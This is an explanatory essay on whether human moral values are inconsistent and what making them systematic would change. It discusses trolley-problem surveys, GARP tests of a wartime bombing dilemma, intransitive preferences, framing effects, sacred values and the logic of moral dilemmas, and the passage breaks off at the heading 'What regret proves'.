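# Would making human values consistent change what they are?

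## What does it mean for values to be inconsistent, and to make them a system?

A value is something that a person or group treats as worth promoting, respecting or protecting, and it shows in their judgements, feelings and choices. Most people hold many values and rarely compare them. When philosophers and psychologists do, the values often seem to conflict, and some have proposed revising them until they are consistent. This raises the questions of whether human values really are inconsistent and how much of them would remain after such a revision.

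The best-known test is a pair of imaginary accidents. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one worker instead. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a very large man, and can stop the trolley only by pushing him into its path. In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, developed both cases from an earlier puzzle by the philosopher Philippa Foot. Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, and reported that everybody she had asked about the footbridge said the bystander may not push the man.

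Larger groups are less unanimous. For *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 website visitors. In the average country, 81 per cent chose to sacrifice the one worker at the switch and 51 per cent chose to push the man. In every country, more people chose the switch than the push. Each visitor judged both cases, so at least three in ten must have accepted the first sacrifice and refused the second. The visitors selected themselves, and roughly a third were young, college-educated men, so the percentages are less reliable than the finding that more people accept the switch. Professional philosophers lean the same way. In a 2020 survey, 63 per cent favoured switching and 13 per cent opposed it on PhilPapers' *Trolley problem* question, while 22 per cent favoured pushing and 56 per cent opposed it on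 PhilPapers' *Footbridge* question.

### What would make the two verdicts contradictory

The verdicts "you may throw the switch" and "you may not push the man" don't contradict each other on their own, because they concern different acts. A contradiction needs two further premises. The first is that cases alike in every morally relevant respect deserve the same verdict, and the second is that these two cases are alike in this way. Few people would dispute the first. The charge of inconsistency therefore rests on the second, which is itself a moral claim that someone who holds both verdicts can reject.

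Thomson rejects it. She argues that toppling a man off a bridge infringes a right of his even if he comes to no harm. Turning a trolley onto another track does not in itself infringe anyone's right, because if the trolley somehow missed the worker, the bystander would not have wronged him. Anyone who accepts that difference can hold both verdicts consistently.

That difference may not be what moves people, however. In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) gave different groups versions of the footbridge case in which the agent either pushed the victim, by hand or with a pole, or used a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. Neither touching the victim nor standing near him detectably changed the ratings, but people judged the act less acceptable when the agent's own muscles supplied the force. A second experiment, about removing a passenger from an overloaded speedboat,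 showed the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (obligatory), the ratings were 2.28 for pushing by hand, 2.33 for pushing with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that the passenger tumbled off the back.

Thomson's principle doesn't predict this. She thought a bystander who wobbles the handrail so that the man falls acts no better than one who shoves him. So her principle may justify judging the switch and footbridge cases differently without being the reason people do. Someone who judges them differently because of muscular force, but agrees on reflection that muscular force is morally irrelevant, is inconsistent by their own standards. The experiments don't show how many people are in that position, because each participant judged only one version and the results are averages. In further tests, force also mattered only when the agent deliberately used it on the victim.

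### Several problems under one name

Writers use "inconsistent" for at least five different conditions, and only some of them are faults in reasoning.

The plainest kind of inconsistency is a contradiction between principles. Suppose someone believes that it is permissible to kill one person whenever that saves five, and also that it is never permissible to kill an innocent person. If turning a trolley would kill one innocent person and save five, these principles together entail that turning it is permissible and that it isn't. To be consistent, the person has to give up at least one of the principles or add an exception to it.

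Preferences can be inconsistent without any contradictory statement, by running in a circle. Someone choosing between three flats might care equally about rent, quiet and light, and prefer whichever flat in a pair is better on two of the three. They could then prefer the first flat to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | A | B | C |
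| Quiet | B | C | A |
| Light | C | A | B |

Suppose a person compares flats on rent, light and quiet, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. Flat A beats B on rent and light, B beats C on rent and quiet, and C beats A on quiet and light. These preferences break transitivity, the rule that if A is better than B and B better than C, then A is better than C. No scores could represent them, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Each comparison looks sensible alone, but whichever flat the person takes, there is another they would rather have.

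A different problem arises when a person's verdict on the same case changes with something nobody thinks relevant, such as the wording of the question or its place in a list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry describes judgements about hypothetical cases as highly sensitive to such factors, even among professional philosophers. *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist* describes an earlier experiment by the same team, in which the order of presentation influenced philosophers about as much as other academics, including on trolley cases. Thomson could defend her verdicts by pointing to a difference between the cases, but a person whose answer depends on the order of the questions has no such difference to point to.

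Sometimes a person can't rank two options. Asked whether a life in music would be better than a life in medicine, many people would say neither, and would also deny that the two are exactly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary in medicine would make it the better option, but often people still wouldn't rank it higher. Philosophers call such options incomparable. Incomparability is more than the lack of a common unit of measurement. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz (2025) stresses in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* that people can have good reasons to put one value ahead of another in a given situation without any scale that measures both. Leaving some options unranked doesn't make a person's values inconsistent.

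Finally, two values may clash only because of how the world happens to be. Queloz borrows the example of someone who would like to be both a concert pianist and a jackhammer operator. These goals clash because today's jackhammers damage the hands. A better jackhammer would remove the clash, so it isn't a contradiction. *On Conforming and Conflicting Values* (2019), a computer science paper, formally distinguishes values that conflict when someone carries out a particular action from values that always conflict. Liberty and equality may always conflict, since on some views a society can sustain more of one only by giving up some of the other. Whether that kind of conflict amounts to a contradiction is the central dispute over value pluralism, the view that there are several basic values that can't be reduced to a single one.

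Disagreement between people is a separate matter. If half a country would push the man and half would not, every citizen may still be consistent. If three flatmates each hold one of the three rankings in the table and vote on the flats two at a time, the majority will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, although no flatmate's own preferences are circular. A finding that "human values" conflict may therefore describe a population in which each person's values are consistent.

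### Consistency and systematicity

Someone could remove every contradiction and every circle from their values and still not have a system. For example, they might judge that Anna was right to visit her friend in hospital as she had promised, that Ben was wrong to read his flatmate's diary, that a fishing village was right to share its catch in a bad year, and that a council was wrong to pull down an old chapel. These judgements are about unconnected events, so they can't contradict each other, and the set is consistent. But no single principle or pair of principles obviously yields all four, and a stranger who knew three of them could not work out the last. The set lacks systematicity, the degree to which a few principles entail many judgements.

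Queloz illustrates the opposite condition with a noughts-and-crosses grid borrowed from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. The grid contains a single x, in the left-hand square of the middle row. If someone deleted the fact that the x is not in the right-hand column, anyone could work it out from the remaining facts: there is only one x, it is not in the top or bottom row, and it is not in the right-hand square of the middle row. The verdict on the chapel cannot be worked out from the other three judgements in this way.

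Values can also form a system without being consistent. The two principles about killing given earlier entail verdicts on a huge number of cases, and opposite verdicts on some of them.

Consistency is also easier to achieve than systematicity. As Queloz points out, one can always make values consistent by adding a qualification, much as astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy added extra circles to the planets' orbits to make them fit observations. "One may kill one person to save five, except by pushing him off a footbridge" keeps both trolley verdicts without contradiction, but it doesn't settle the trapdoor case. Systematicity rules out such qualifications, because a short list of principles has no room for an exception per case. To systematise a set of values is to revise it until it is consistent and also follows from a small number of principles. If that process changes people's values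 a great deal, the demand for few principles is probably the main reason, since anyone willing to accept a long list of exceptions can usually be consistent and keep their convictions.

People have long argued for such a system or warned against one. Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that the rules of common-sense morality are too vague and conflict too often to serve as first principles, and that utilitarianism could put them in order. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), kept a list of several basic duties and gave them no fixed ranking. John Rawls supplied a method, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* entry describes as adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they agree. Isaiah Berlin held that people can achieve some of their ends only at the expense of others. The anthropologist Edmund Leach described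 in *Political Systems of Highland Burma* (1954) how Kachin communities lived with two opposed ideals of political order, one hierarchical and one egalitarian. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the question because they want to state human values precisely enough for a machine to follow. Joshua Greene, of the footbridge experiments, wrote in 2016 that before putting values into machines "we have to figure out how to make our values clear and consistent" (quoted by Queloz). Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks an explicit and complete statement is out of reach, partly because people are unaware of many of the values they act on. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes something more modest, a kind of grammar that would fix the form of a value statement but leave open which values people hold.

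### What a value consists of

Whether making values consistent changes them depends on what a value consists of. A value has three parts: the judgments it leads to, its weight against other values, and the concepts and reasons people use to understand and justify it. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

Suppose a woman values keeping promises. She thinks it wrong to skip a promised lunch for a better invitation, but right to skip it to drive an injured stranger to hospital. As a rough rule, she will break a promise only if keeping it would be at least ten times as bad for other people as breaking it would be for the person she promised. Her reason is that a promise gives that person a claim on her.

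Suppose she has always thought it fine to break promises to small children, who soon forget. One day she notices that a child has the same claim on her as anyone else, and she reverses that verdict. Her reasons and the weight she gives to promises stay the same. Or suppose her threshold drops from ten times to five. The lunch invitation still falls far short of it and the injured stranger still far exceeds it, so both verdicts stand, and only a case in between would show the change. Or suppose she comes to think promises bind because the practice of promising benefits everyone, and no longer because they create personal claims. She may still judge every case she has met as she did before.

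Real values are harder to separate into parts than this. Heylighen observes that people who agree on avoiding harm may disagree on whether junk food, drugs or abortion count as harmful, and this difference in their concepts of harm soon leads to different verdicts. He is equally doubtful that people can weight their values precisely. Someone choosing a product may be sure that sustainability matters more than safety, but not know whether it matters three times as much or one and a half times as much.

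Changing the reason for a set of judgments can leave those judgments intact but change the verdict on another case. Foot and Thomson agree that the driver of a runaway trolley may steer it away from five people and onto one, and that a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. On Thomson's account, Foot explains this by holding that killing one is worse than letting five die. A surgeon who does nothing lets five die, whereas a driver who does nothing kills five. Thomson appeals instead to rights and to whether the agent redirects an existing threat. Both explanations fit these two cases, but they give different verdicts on a bystander who could divert the trolley by throwing a switch. A bystander who does nothing lets five die and one who throws the switch kills one, so Foot's principle forbids throwing it, while Thomson's allows it.

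## How inconsistent are people's moral judgements?

Trolley cases are a poor way to measure inconsistency because someone who gives different verdicts on the switch and the footbridge may see a relevant difference between them. Each case also allows only two answers, so a person who wants to give some weight to both sides can't express that. Economists avoid these problems with a test called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). They give a person a series of choices in which only the quantities change, and check whether one stable ranking of the outcomes could have produced all the answers.

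### Two answers that no ranking allows

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) applied GARP to a moral question. Participants read about a war between two countries, A and B. B's rulers started it against the will of their civilians, and the soldiers on both sides are conscripts. A is certain to win, but it can end the war sooner by bombing B's civilians. The more civilians it kills, the fewer soldiers die. Participants said which combination of deaths they felt was morally right.

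The numbers varied from one scenario to the next. Two of the scenarios offered these options, in millions of deaths:

| | Options (civilians killed / soldiers killed) |
|---|---|
| War 1 | 0 / 6, 1 / 4, 2 / 2, 3 / 0 |
| War 2 | 0 / 7, 1 / 4, 2 / 0 |

Suppose someone picks 3 / 0 in War 1 and 1 / 4 in War 2. The first answer implies that 3 / 0 is at least as right as 1 / 4, which was also on offer. The second implies that 1 / 4 is at least as right as 2 / 0. So 3 / 0 must be at least as right as 2 / 0. But 2 / 0 spares a million more civilians and costs no soldiers, so anyone who values civilian lives must think it better. No ranking that counts each death as bad could produce both answers. (Guzmán and colleagues ran their test on lives saved instead of deaths, and this pair fails it that way too.)

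GARP extends this reasoning to chains of any length. If a series of choices implies that one outcome is at least as right as another, no choice may imply that the second is more right than the first. Each new scenario creates more chains, so it is harder to avoid a violation in a long series. GARP does not specify which ranking a person ought to have, so someone who never bombs anyone and someone who always bombs as many civilians as possible both pass the test.

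### How people answered the war dilemma

Guzmán and colleagues recruited 1,745 American adults online in 2016. Each person judged 21 scenarios twice. In one set, neither the civilians nor the soldiers were willing participants in the war. In the other, 845 of the adults judged a version in which the civilians had supported the war, and 900 judged one in which the soldiers had volunteered. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian killed saved between 1.17 and 7 of them. Fifteen of the 21 scenarios included at least one compromise, an option that killed some civilians but fewer than the maximum.

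Seventy-one per cent of participants chose a compromise at least once. These choices were rarely accidental, since in each version of the war, 85 per cent of those who compromised did so three times or more. The choices were also mostly consistent. The table gives the results for the version in which nobody was willing, along with those for three groups of simulated participants.

| | No GARP violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
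|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulation: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulation: answers drawn at the rates participants gave them in each scenario | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Simulation: perfectly consistent answers with one random slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other two versions, 77 and 78 per cent of participants had no violations. The figures for all participants somewhat overstate consistency, because they include people who gave the same extreme answer 21 times and so could not have violations. The 59 per cent among people who compromised is more informative, and it is still well above the rate expected from a perfectly consistent person who gave one answer by accident.

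The answers also allowed the researchers to estimate how heavily the average participant weighed civilians against soldiers. With slight rounding, their formula for the rightness of an outcome is

rightness = √(α × civilians spared) + √((1 − α) × soldiers saved)

where α is the weight on civilians' lives and 0.5 means equal concern. Because of the square roots, each further million saved in one group adds less than the million before, which is why a mixture often scores higher than either extreme. The fitted weight was 0.61 when nobody was willing, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered.

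Suppose 6 million soldiers are at risk in a war, and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. With these weights, the fitted formula's best option is to kill about 2.0 million civilians if nobody is willing, 2.4 million if the civilians supported the war, and 1.1 million if the soldiers volunteered.

Someone can value a civilian's life at 0.49 in one war and 0.80 in another without being inconsistent, because the two wars differ in who chose to take part, and most people think that is morally relevant. A single principle, that those who accept a risk have a weaker claim to protection from it, would produce these weights. Individual answers fit this principle well. Sixty-nine per cent of participants never sacrificed more people from a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing, compared with under 1 per cent of simulated participants who responded only to the numbers. A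 critic might reply that supporting a war is very different from agreeing to be bombed. Participants who accepted that on reflection would have to revise their answers because they had changed their minds about what matters, not because the answers contradicted each other.

### Greene's objection

The war study also challenged Joshua Greene's account of the trolley verdicts. On that account, as *Moral judgment as information processing* (2015) describes it, intuitive emotional responses produce most judgements about rights and duties, while controlled reasoning supports judgements that favour the greater good. In 2012 Fiery Cushman and Greene suggested that the emotional response acts as an alarm, creating a demand that people can't weigh against anything else. They called this speculative and asked for a test. If they were right, participants in the war study should have switched directly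 between bombing nobody and bombing as many as possible.

Greene argued in a letter, *The dual-process theory of moral judgment does not deny that people can...* (2023), that the theory allows for compromises and for people who respond to the numbers. He cited earlier work on how the brain integrates emotional and utilitarian assessments. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that compromises were only half of their finding, and the other half was that the compromises satisfied GARP. Responding to the numbers doesn't ensure this, since the simulated participants who did so had a median of 45 violations. They added that the earlier work Greene cited doesn't specify how many civilians should die, so it can't predict a consistent series of answers.

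The reply is convincing against an absolute alarm, but the evidence for a specialised mental system that finds the most right option is weaker. At least one inflexible rule can produce compromises that respect GARP, although Guzmán and colleagues write that none can. A person who always chose the midpoint, sparing half the civilians and saving half the soldiers, would pass apart from rounding, because the midpoint also maximises the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. Not everyone can have followed this rule, since on average participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. But a person can pass GARP with very little thought. Greene has since accepted, in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), that the dual-process theory "gets much right, but needs revision", while maintaining that studies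 of brain lesions support two distinct processes. Whichever account of the mechanism is correct, most participants' answers to this dilemma were consistent.

### Preferences that run in a circle

The best-known evidence that people's choices can be inconsistent comes from gambles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce circular preferences like those of the flat-hunter who compares rent, quiet and light. He used a series of five gambles, starting with a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 and ending with an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00. Each gamble offered a slightly better chance of a slightly smaller prize than the one before. He showed the chances as sectors of a disc, without numbers, so that small differences were hard to see. He expected some people to ignore these differences and choose the larger prize when comparing adjacent gambles, but to choose the better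 chance when the gambles were far apart in the series. Such a person would prefer the first gamble to the second, the second to the third, and so on to the fifth, but would also prefer the fifth to the first.

Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed likely to make circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. These students compared every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. For six of them, the choices they made most often formed a circle, and Tversky calculated that five of these results were statistically significant.

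A second experiment came closer to a judgement of value. Students decided which of two applicants a college should admit, based on scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Among 15 students selected from 36, choices formed a circle in about 31 per cent of the sets of three applicants, compared with the 20 per cent that Tversky expected from people with transitive preferences who sometimes waver. None of the students noticed. When one was shown his record, he said "I must have made a mistake somewhere", but when he heard the rule behind his choices, he called it a reasonable way to choose.

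Tversky chose participants and options to find out whether circles could be produced reliably, so we can't infer much from his results about how common circles are. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) also question whether he found any. They imagine a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. Over many meetings, she picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. Her majority choices form a circle, even though her ranking on any given day is transitive. She picks whichever place is nearer to where she taught that day, so her ranking changes from day to day.

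A changing ranking still leaves a trace that researchers can test for. Suppose another adviser prefers A to B on 90 per cent of days and B to C on 90 per cent of days. Both preferences must hold together on at least 80 per cent of days, and on all of those days a transitive person prefers A to C. If he picks A over C only 70 per cent of the time, no mixture of transitive rankings can explain his choices. In general, with P for the proportion of times a person picks the first option over the second,

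P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1

The sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1 for the first adviser and 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1 for the second. When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight gamblers, only one failed by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. One student failed by a statistically significant margin, on two of the sets.

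This seemed to settle the matter for some years, and *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* (2025) still cites Regenwetter and colleagues for the view that violations are relatively scarce. But a person can pass their test by chance, or because it allows the ranking to change at every choice. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) reanalysed Tversky's data and four replications, which together began with 116 people. They compared models that allow circular preferences with models that forbid them. A model with circular majorities had the strongest support for about 35 per cent of the 116. But for roughly a third of that group, the choices also fitted a transitive ranking that changes over time, as the adviser's did. For the other 26 people, or 22 per cent of the 116, no mixture of transitive rankings could reproduce the best-fitting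 model. None of the 26 came from the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues.

Response times are another way to separate real circles from wavering. People take longer over close decisions and make more errors in them, so a circle that results from error should usually contain at least one slow choice. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) applied this idea to two existing gambling datasets. In one, participants' majority choices violated transitivity in 21 per cent of the possible cycles, and in 54 per cent of those violations every choice was fast. In the other, they violated it in 15 per cent of possible cycles, and in 90 per cent of those violations every choice was fast. In the most common pattern, which resembled Tversky's, people accepted a series of small exchanges of money for probability and then reversed them all in one large exchange.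 One of these datasets is also among the five that Ranyard and colleagues used, so the two analyses aren't fully independent.

These studies suggest that a minority of people have truly circular preferences in a task designed to produce them, and even in that task most possible circles don't appear. The task also used gambles rather than moral choices. The war dilemma produced few GARP violations, and any circle there would count as one.

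### The same choice in different words

Larger inconsistencies appear when the wording of the question changes. The standard example comes from Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the first.

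The two descriptions give the same numbers of living and dead. Each student read one of them, chosen at random, so the gap of 50 percentage points implies that about half the students or more would have chosen the other programme if they had read the other description. In 2014 the Many Labs project, in which 36 research groups repeated a set of classic experiments, found the effect again at roughly half its original size.

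Some of this inconsistency may come from ambiguity. The psychologist David Mandel pointed out in 2014 that readers can take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. On that reading, the two versions describe different outcomes. In his experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the text said "exactly". But the order of the questions, which is also irrelevant, affects even philosophers' answers to trolley cases.

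People's answers also depend on how they are asked to give them. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reviews experiments in which people often choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Either their preferences are circular, or choosing and pricing draw out different preferences. If the second explanation is right, a person can have a consistent ranking under each method but no single ranking across both.

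In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec found that an arbitrary number could change how much people would pay for products while leaving the order in which they valued them largely intact. They asked business students to write down the last two digits of their social security number, say whether they would pay that many dollars for each of several products, and then state the most they would pay. The fifth of students with the highest numbers offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Yet almost all the students offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. In other experiments, the researchers paid people to listen to unpleasant noises. An arbitrary first figure changed how much people demanded, but everyone still asked for more money to endure a longer noise.

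Any one student's prices would have suggested sensible and stable values. Only a comparison between students revealed that a random number had influenced how high those prices were. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak effects of this kind for consumer goods, and in 2014 Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect than the original. The size of the arbitrary part is therefore uncertain, and it is presumably smaller for judgements about killing than for the prices of keyboards. But the experiment shows a limit of GARP, which tests only whether choices are consistent with each other and so would have missed the random number's influence.

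### Loose beliefs and refused trades

Two other bodies of research often appear as evidence that people's values are inconsistent, although what they found is mostly something else.

The political scientist Philip Converse argued in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) that most Americans' political opinions had little to do with each other. The average correlation between opinions on different domestic issues was 0.53 among candidates for Congress in 1958, but only 0.23 in the general public. Knowing a voter's view on federal aid to schools therefore didn't help much in guessing their view on public housing. Converse also followed the same citizens over four years and found that on some questions many changed sides as if they were answering at random.

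Weak correlations show that people's opinions are unsystematic, but not that they are inconsistent. A voter can want more federal money for schools and less for housing without contradiction, and may have good reasons for both. Candidates' opinions may also go together because parties bundle them, rather than because one follows from another. The changes over time are stronger evidence of inconsistency, but the survey questions cause some of them. In 2008 Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder showed that opinions are much more stable when researchers measure them by averaging a person's answers to many questions on the same subject.

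Psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied values that people refuse to trade at all, which they called sacred. In a 2000 study, participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for a child's liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. Participants condemned an administrator who chose the other needs. They also thought less of one who took a long time to decide to save the child than of one who decided at once. When the administrator instead had to choose which of two children would receive the only available liver, participants thought better of him if he took a long time to decide. Tetlock called trading a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off, and choosing between two sacred values a tragic one.

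Refusing taboo trade-offs is consistent in itself. A person who ranks every outcome by the number of lives saved, and looks at the cost only to break ties, has a transitive ranking and will pass GARP. But that person is inconsistent if they also drive to work, or vote for a health budget that leaves some treatments unfunded, since both mean accepting some risk of death in return for something less than a life. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that many people who called a value absolute would allow exceptions once they had to think of counterexamples, or when the harm was unlikely and small and the benefit large. This implies that people often state such values more strictly than they hold them.

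Responses to the war dilemma are consistent with this. The dilemma is a tragic trade-off because it pits lives against lives, and 71 per cent of participants were willing to kill some civilians and let some soldiers die. The responses don't show whether participants would have been as consistent, or willing to answer at all, if the bombing had saved money instead of lives.

### Orderly within a situation, less so across situations

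The evidence best fits the idea that people rank outcomes in an orderly way in a given situation, but that their ranking can change when the situation does. It doesn't fit the view that they have one stable ranking, or the view that their judgements are chaotic.

Guzmán and colleagues propose something similar, that the mind builds a ranking when a dilemma arises and discards it afterwards. Seventy-eight per cent of their participants gave different answers in the two versions of the war. Of these, 49 per cent had no GARP violations in either version, and 86 per cent had seven or fewer in each. The students who priced keyboards were also consistent, relative to whatever number they had started from. Tversky's gamblers are an exception, because their preferences went in circles within a single series of choices. But they were a selected few, and he had designed the options to mislead them.

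Whether a new ranking is a fault depends on what caused it. Most people would defend willingness, the cause in the war study, as a reason for changing a ranking, but hardly anyone would defend the switch between "saved" and "die" in the disease problem. A study could separate these two kinds of change by giving the same people a long series of dilemmas in two versions that they agree are morally equivalent, and applying GARP to all the answers at once. Guzmán and colleagues applied it to each version separately, so their high rates of consistency don't show whether irrelevant changes would have affected the answers. Some theorists go further and hold that no stable preferences underlie the changing rankings.

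None of these experiments tests whether the general principles a person accepts contradict each other or contradict that person's verdicts on cases. Someone could pass GARP on all 42 war scenarios while believing both that killing innocent people is always wrong and that A should bomb a million of them. The war dilemma also involves only two goods, both measured in lives. Most moral conflicts are between things that nobody has counted, such as loyalty to a friend and honesty towards an employer, whose quantities are hard to vary in the way GARP requires.

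The gambling and war experiments can't detect incomparability either, because they made people choose. Regenwetter and colleagues criticise the transitivity studies for not letting participants say that they are indifferent or have no preference. A person who can't rank two options must still pick one and may pick the other next time, which looks in the data like a change of mind or a careless answer.

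## Is a conflict between values a contradiction?

People sometimes conclude that they ought to do each of two things when they can do only one. Philosophers call this a moral dilemma and disagree about whether anyone who believes they are in one has contradicted themselves. In a standard example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a French student during the Second World War wanted to join the Free French forces, partly because his brother had died in the German offensive of 1940. But he lived with his mother, and he was her one consolation. He believed that he ought to stay with her and that he ought to fight.

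### From two obligations to a contradiction

The student's two beliefs don't contradict each other as they stand. The contradictory of "I ought to go" is "it is not the case that I ought to go", and he doesn't believe that. The best-known argument for a contradiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* entry sets out, adds two general principles about obligation. With O for "he ought to", A for staying and B for going, it runs as follows:

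1. He ought to stay: O(A).
2. He ought to go: O(B).
3. He can't do both.
4. If he ought to do each of two things, he ought to do both: if O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B).
5. If he ought to do something, he can do it.
6. From 1, 2 and 4, he ought to do both: O(A and B).
7. From 3 and 5, it is not the case that he ought to do both: not O(A and B).

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other. Line 3 is a fact of the case, so avoiding the contradiction requires giving up line 1, 2, 4 or 5. Philosophers call line 4 the agglomeration principle and line 5 "ought implies can".

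E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected line 5 and accepted that people can have obligations they cannot meet. Earl Conee and Michael Zimmerman kept both principles and concluded that lines 1 and 2 are never true together. Bernard Williams, in *Ethical Consistency* (1965), rejected agglomeration. He pointed out that similar principles fail elsewhere. For example, Tom may want to marry Susan and want to marry Joan without wanting to marry both.

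In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen defends Williams's view of moral conflict but thinks that dropping agglomeration altogether was too crude. If someone ought to feed the dog and ought to ring their mother, they surely ought to do both, and without line 4 that doesn't follow. Beirlaen therefore keeps the principle for cases where the person can do both. Anyone who accepts line 5 has a reason for this restriction besides rescuing dilemmas, since they already believe that nobody has an obligation to do the impossible.

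A second argument doesn't use agglomeration. If the student goes, he can't stay. So if he ought to go, it seems that he ought not to stay, but by line 1 he ought to stay. This becomes a contradiction once we add the principle that no act can be both obligatory and forbidden. According to the Stanford entry, this argument is harder to resist because its principles seem closer to being true by definition.

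Defenders of dilemmas usually reject the step from "he ought to go" to "he ought not to stay". That step depends on the principle that if one thing is obligatory, so is whatever necessarily goes with it, and there are reasons to doubt this principle that are unrelated to dilemmas. Suppose a passer-by ought to help a man beaten by robbers. Nobody can help a beaten man unless someone has beaten him, so the principle seems to imply that someone ought to have beaten him. The logician Ruth Barcan Marcus rejected the principle in 1996. She also rejected the rule that no act is both obligatory and forbidden, because dilemmas break it, but that reason won't persuade anyone who doubts that dilemmas exist.

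Both arguments are about what a person ought to do once everything has been taken into account. W. D. Ross thought an adequate moral theory should leave no room for dilemmas, but he accepted that values can conflict. He held that a promise always gives a person a reason to keep it, but that keeping it is a binding duty only if nothing outweighs that reason. On that view, the student has weighty reasons on both sides but no contradictory obligations. So even someone who rejects dilemmas can accept that a person's values conflict without contradicting each other.

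### Rules that everyone could obey

Marcus had already argued in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) that philosophers' test for consistency was too strict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* entry explains, they usually called a moral code inconsistent if any situation, real or possible, would prevent someone from meeting all its demands. Logicians call a set of sentences consistent if there are possible circumstances in which they are all true. Marcus proposed that a set of rules is likewise consistent if there are possible circumstances in which people can obey them all.

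She illustrated this with a card game. Two players divide a shuffled pack and turn up their top cards, one pair at a time. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, each rule picks a different winner. But the rules are consistent, because the cards could fall so that this never happens. If the pack has only a red ace, a red two, a black ace and a black two, there are three ways to pair the cards, and the rules clash only in the one where the red ace meets the black two.

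By this definition, a duty to keep promises is consistent with a duty to prevent harm, because in some possible world keeping a promise never harms anyone. The two principles about killing in the trolley example are inconsistent, because one permits an act that the other forbids.

Marcus's test is easy to pass. A defence lawyer has a duty to keep a client's secrets and a duty to tell the court if the client lies under oath. These duties pass the test because she could keep both in a world where clients never lie, but that doesn't help her when a client does lie. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, argues that an adequate moral theory must still rule out dilemmas. One reason is that people want a theory to guide their actions, and in a dilemma they can't follow both of its instructions. This is a serious objection to the theory's usefulness, but it doesn't show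 that the theory contradicts itself.

Marcus thought people have a further duty to arrange their lives and institutions so that dilemmas are rare, without changing their moral rules. For example, someone who keeps a careful diary seldom promises the same evening to two friends. She also pointed out that a morality with only one principle could still produce dilemmas. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. Her duty to protect her children requires her to save each of them, but she can't save both. Those who deny that there are genuine dilemmas answer that her duty is to save one child or the other, just as a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either.

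### What regret proves

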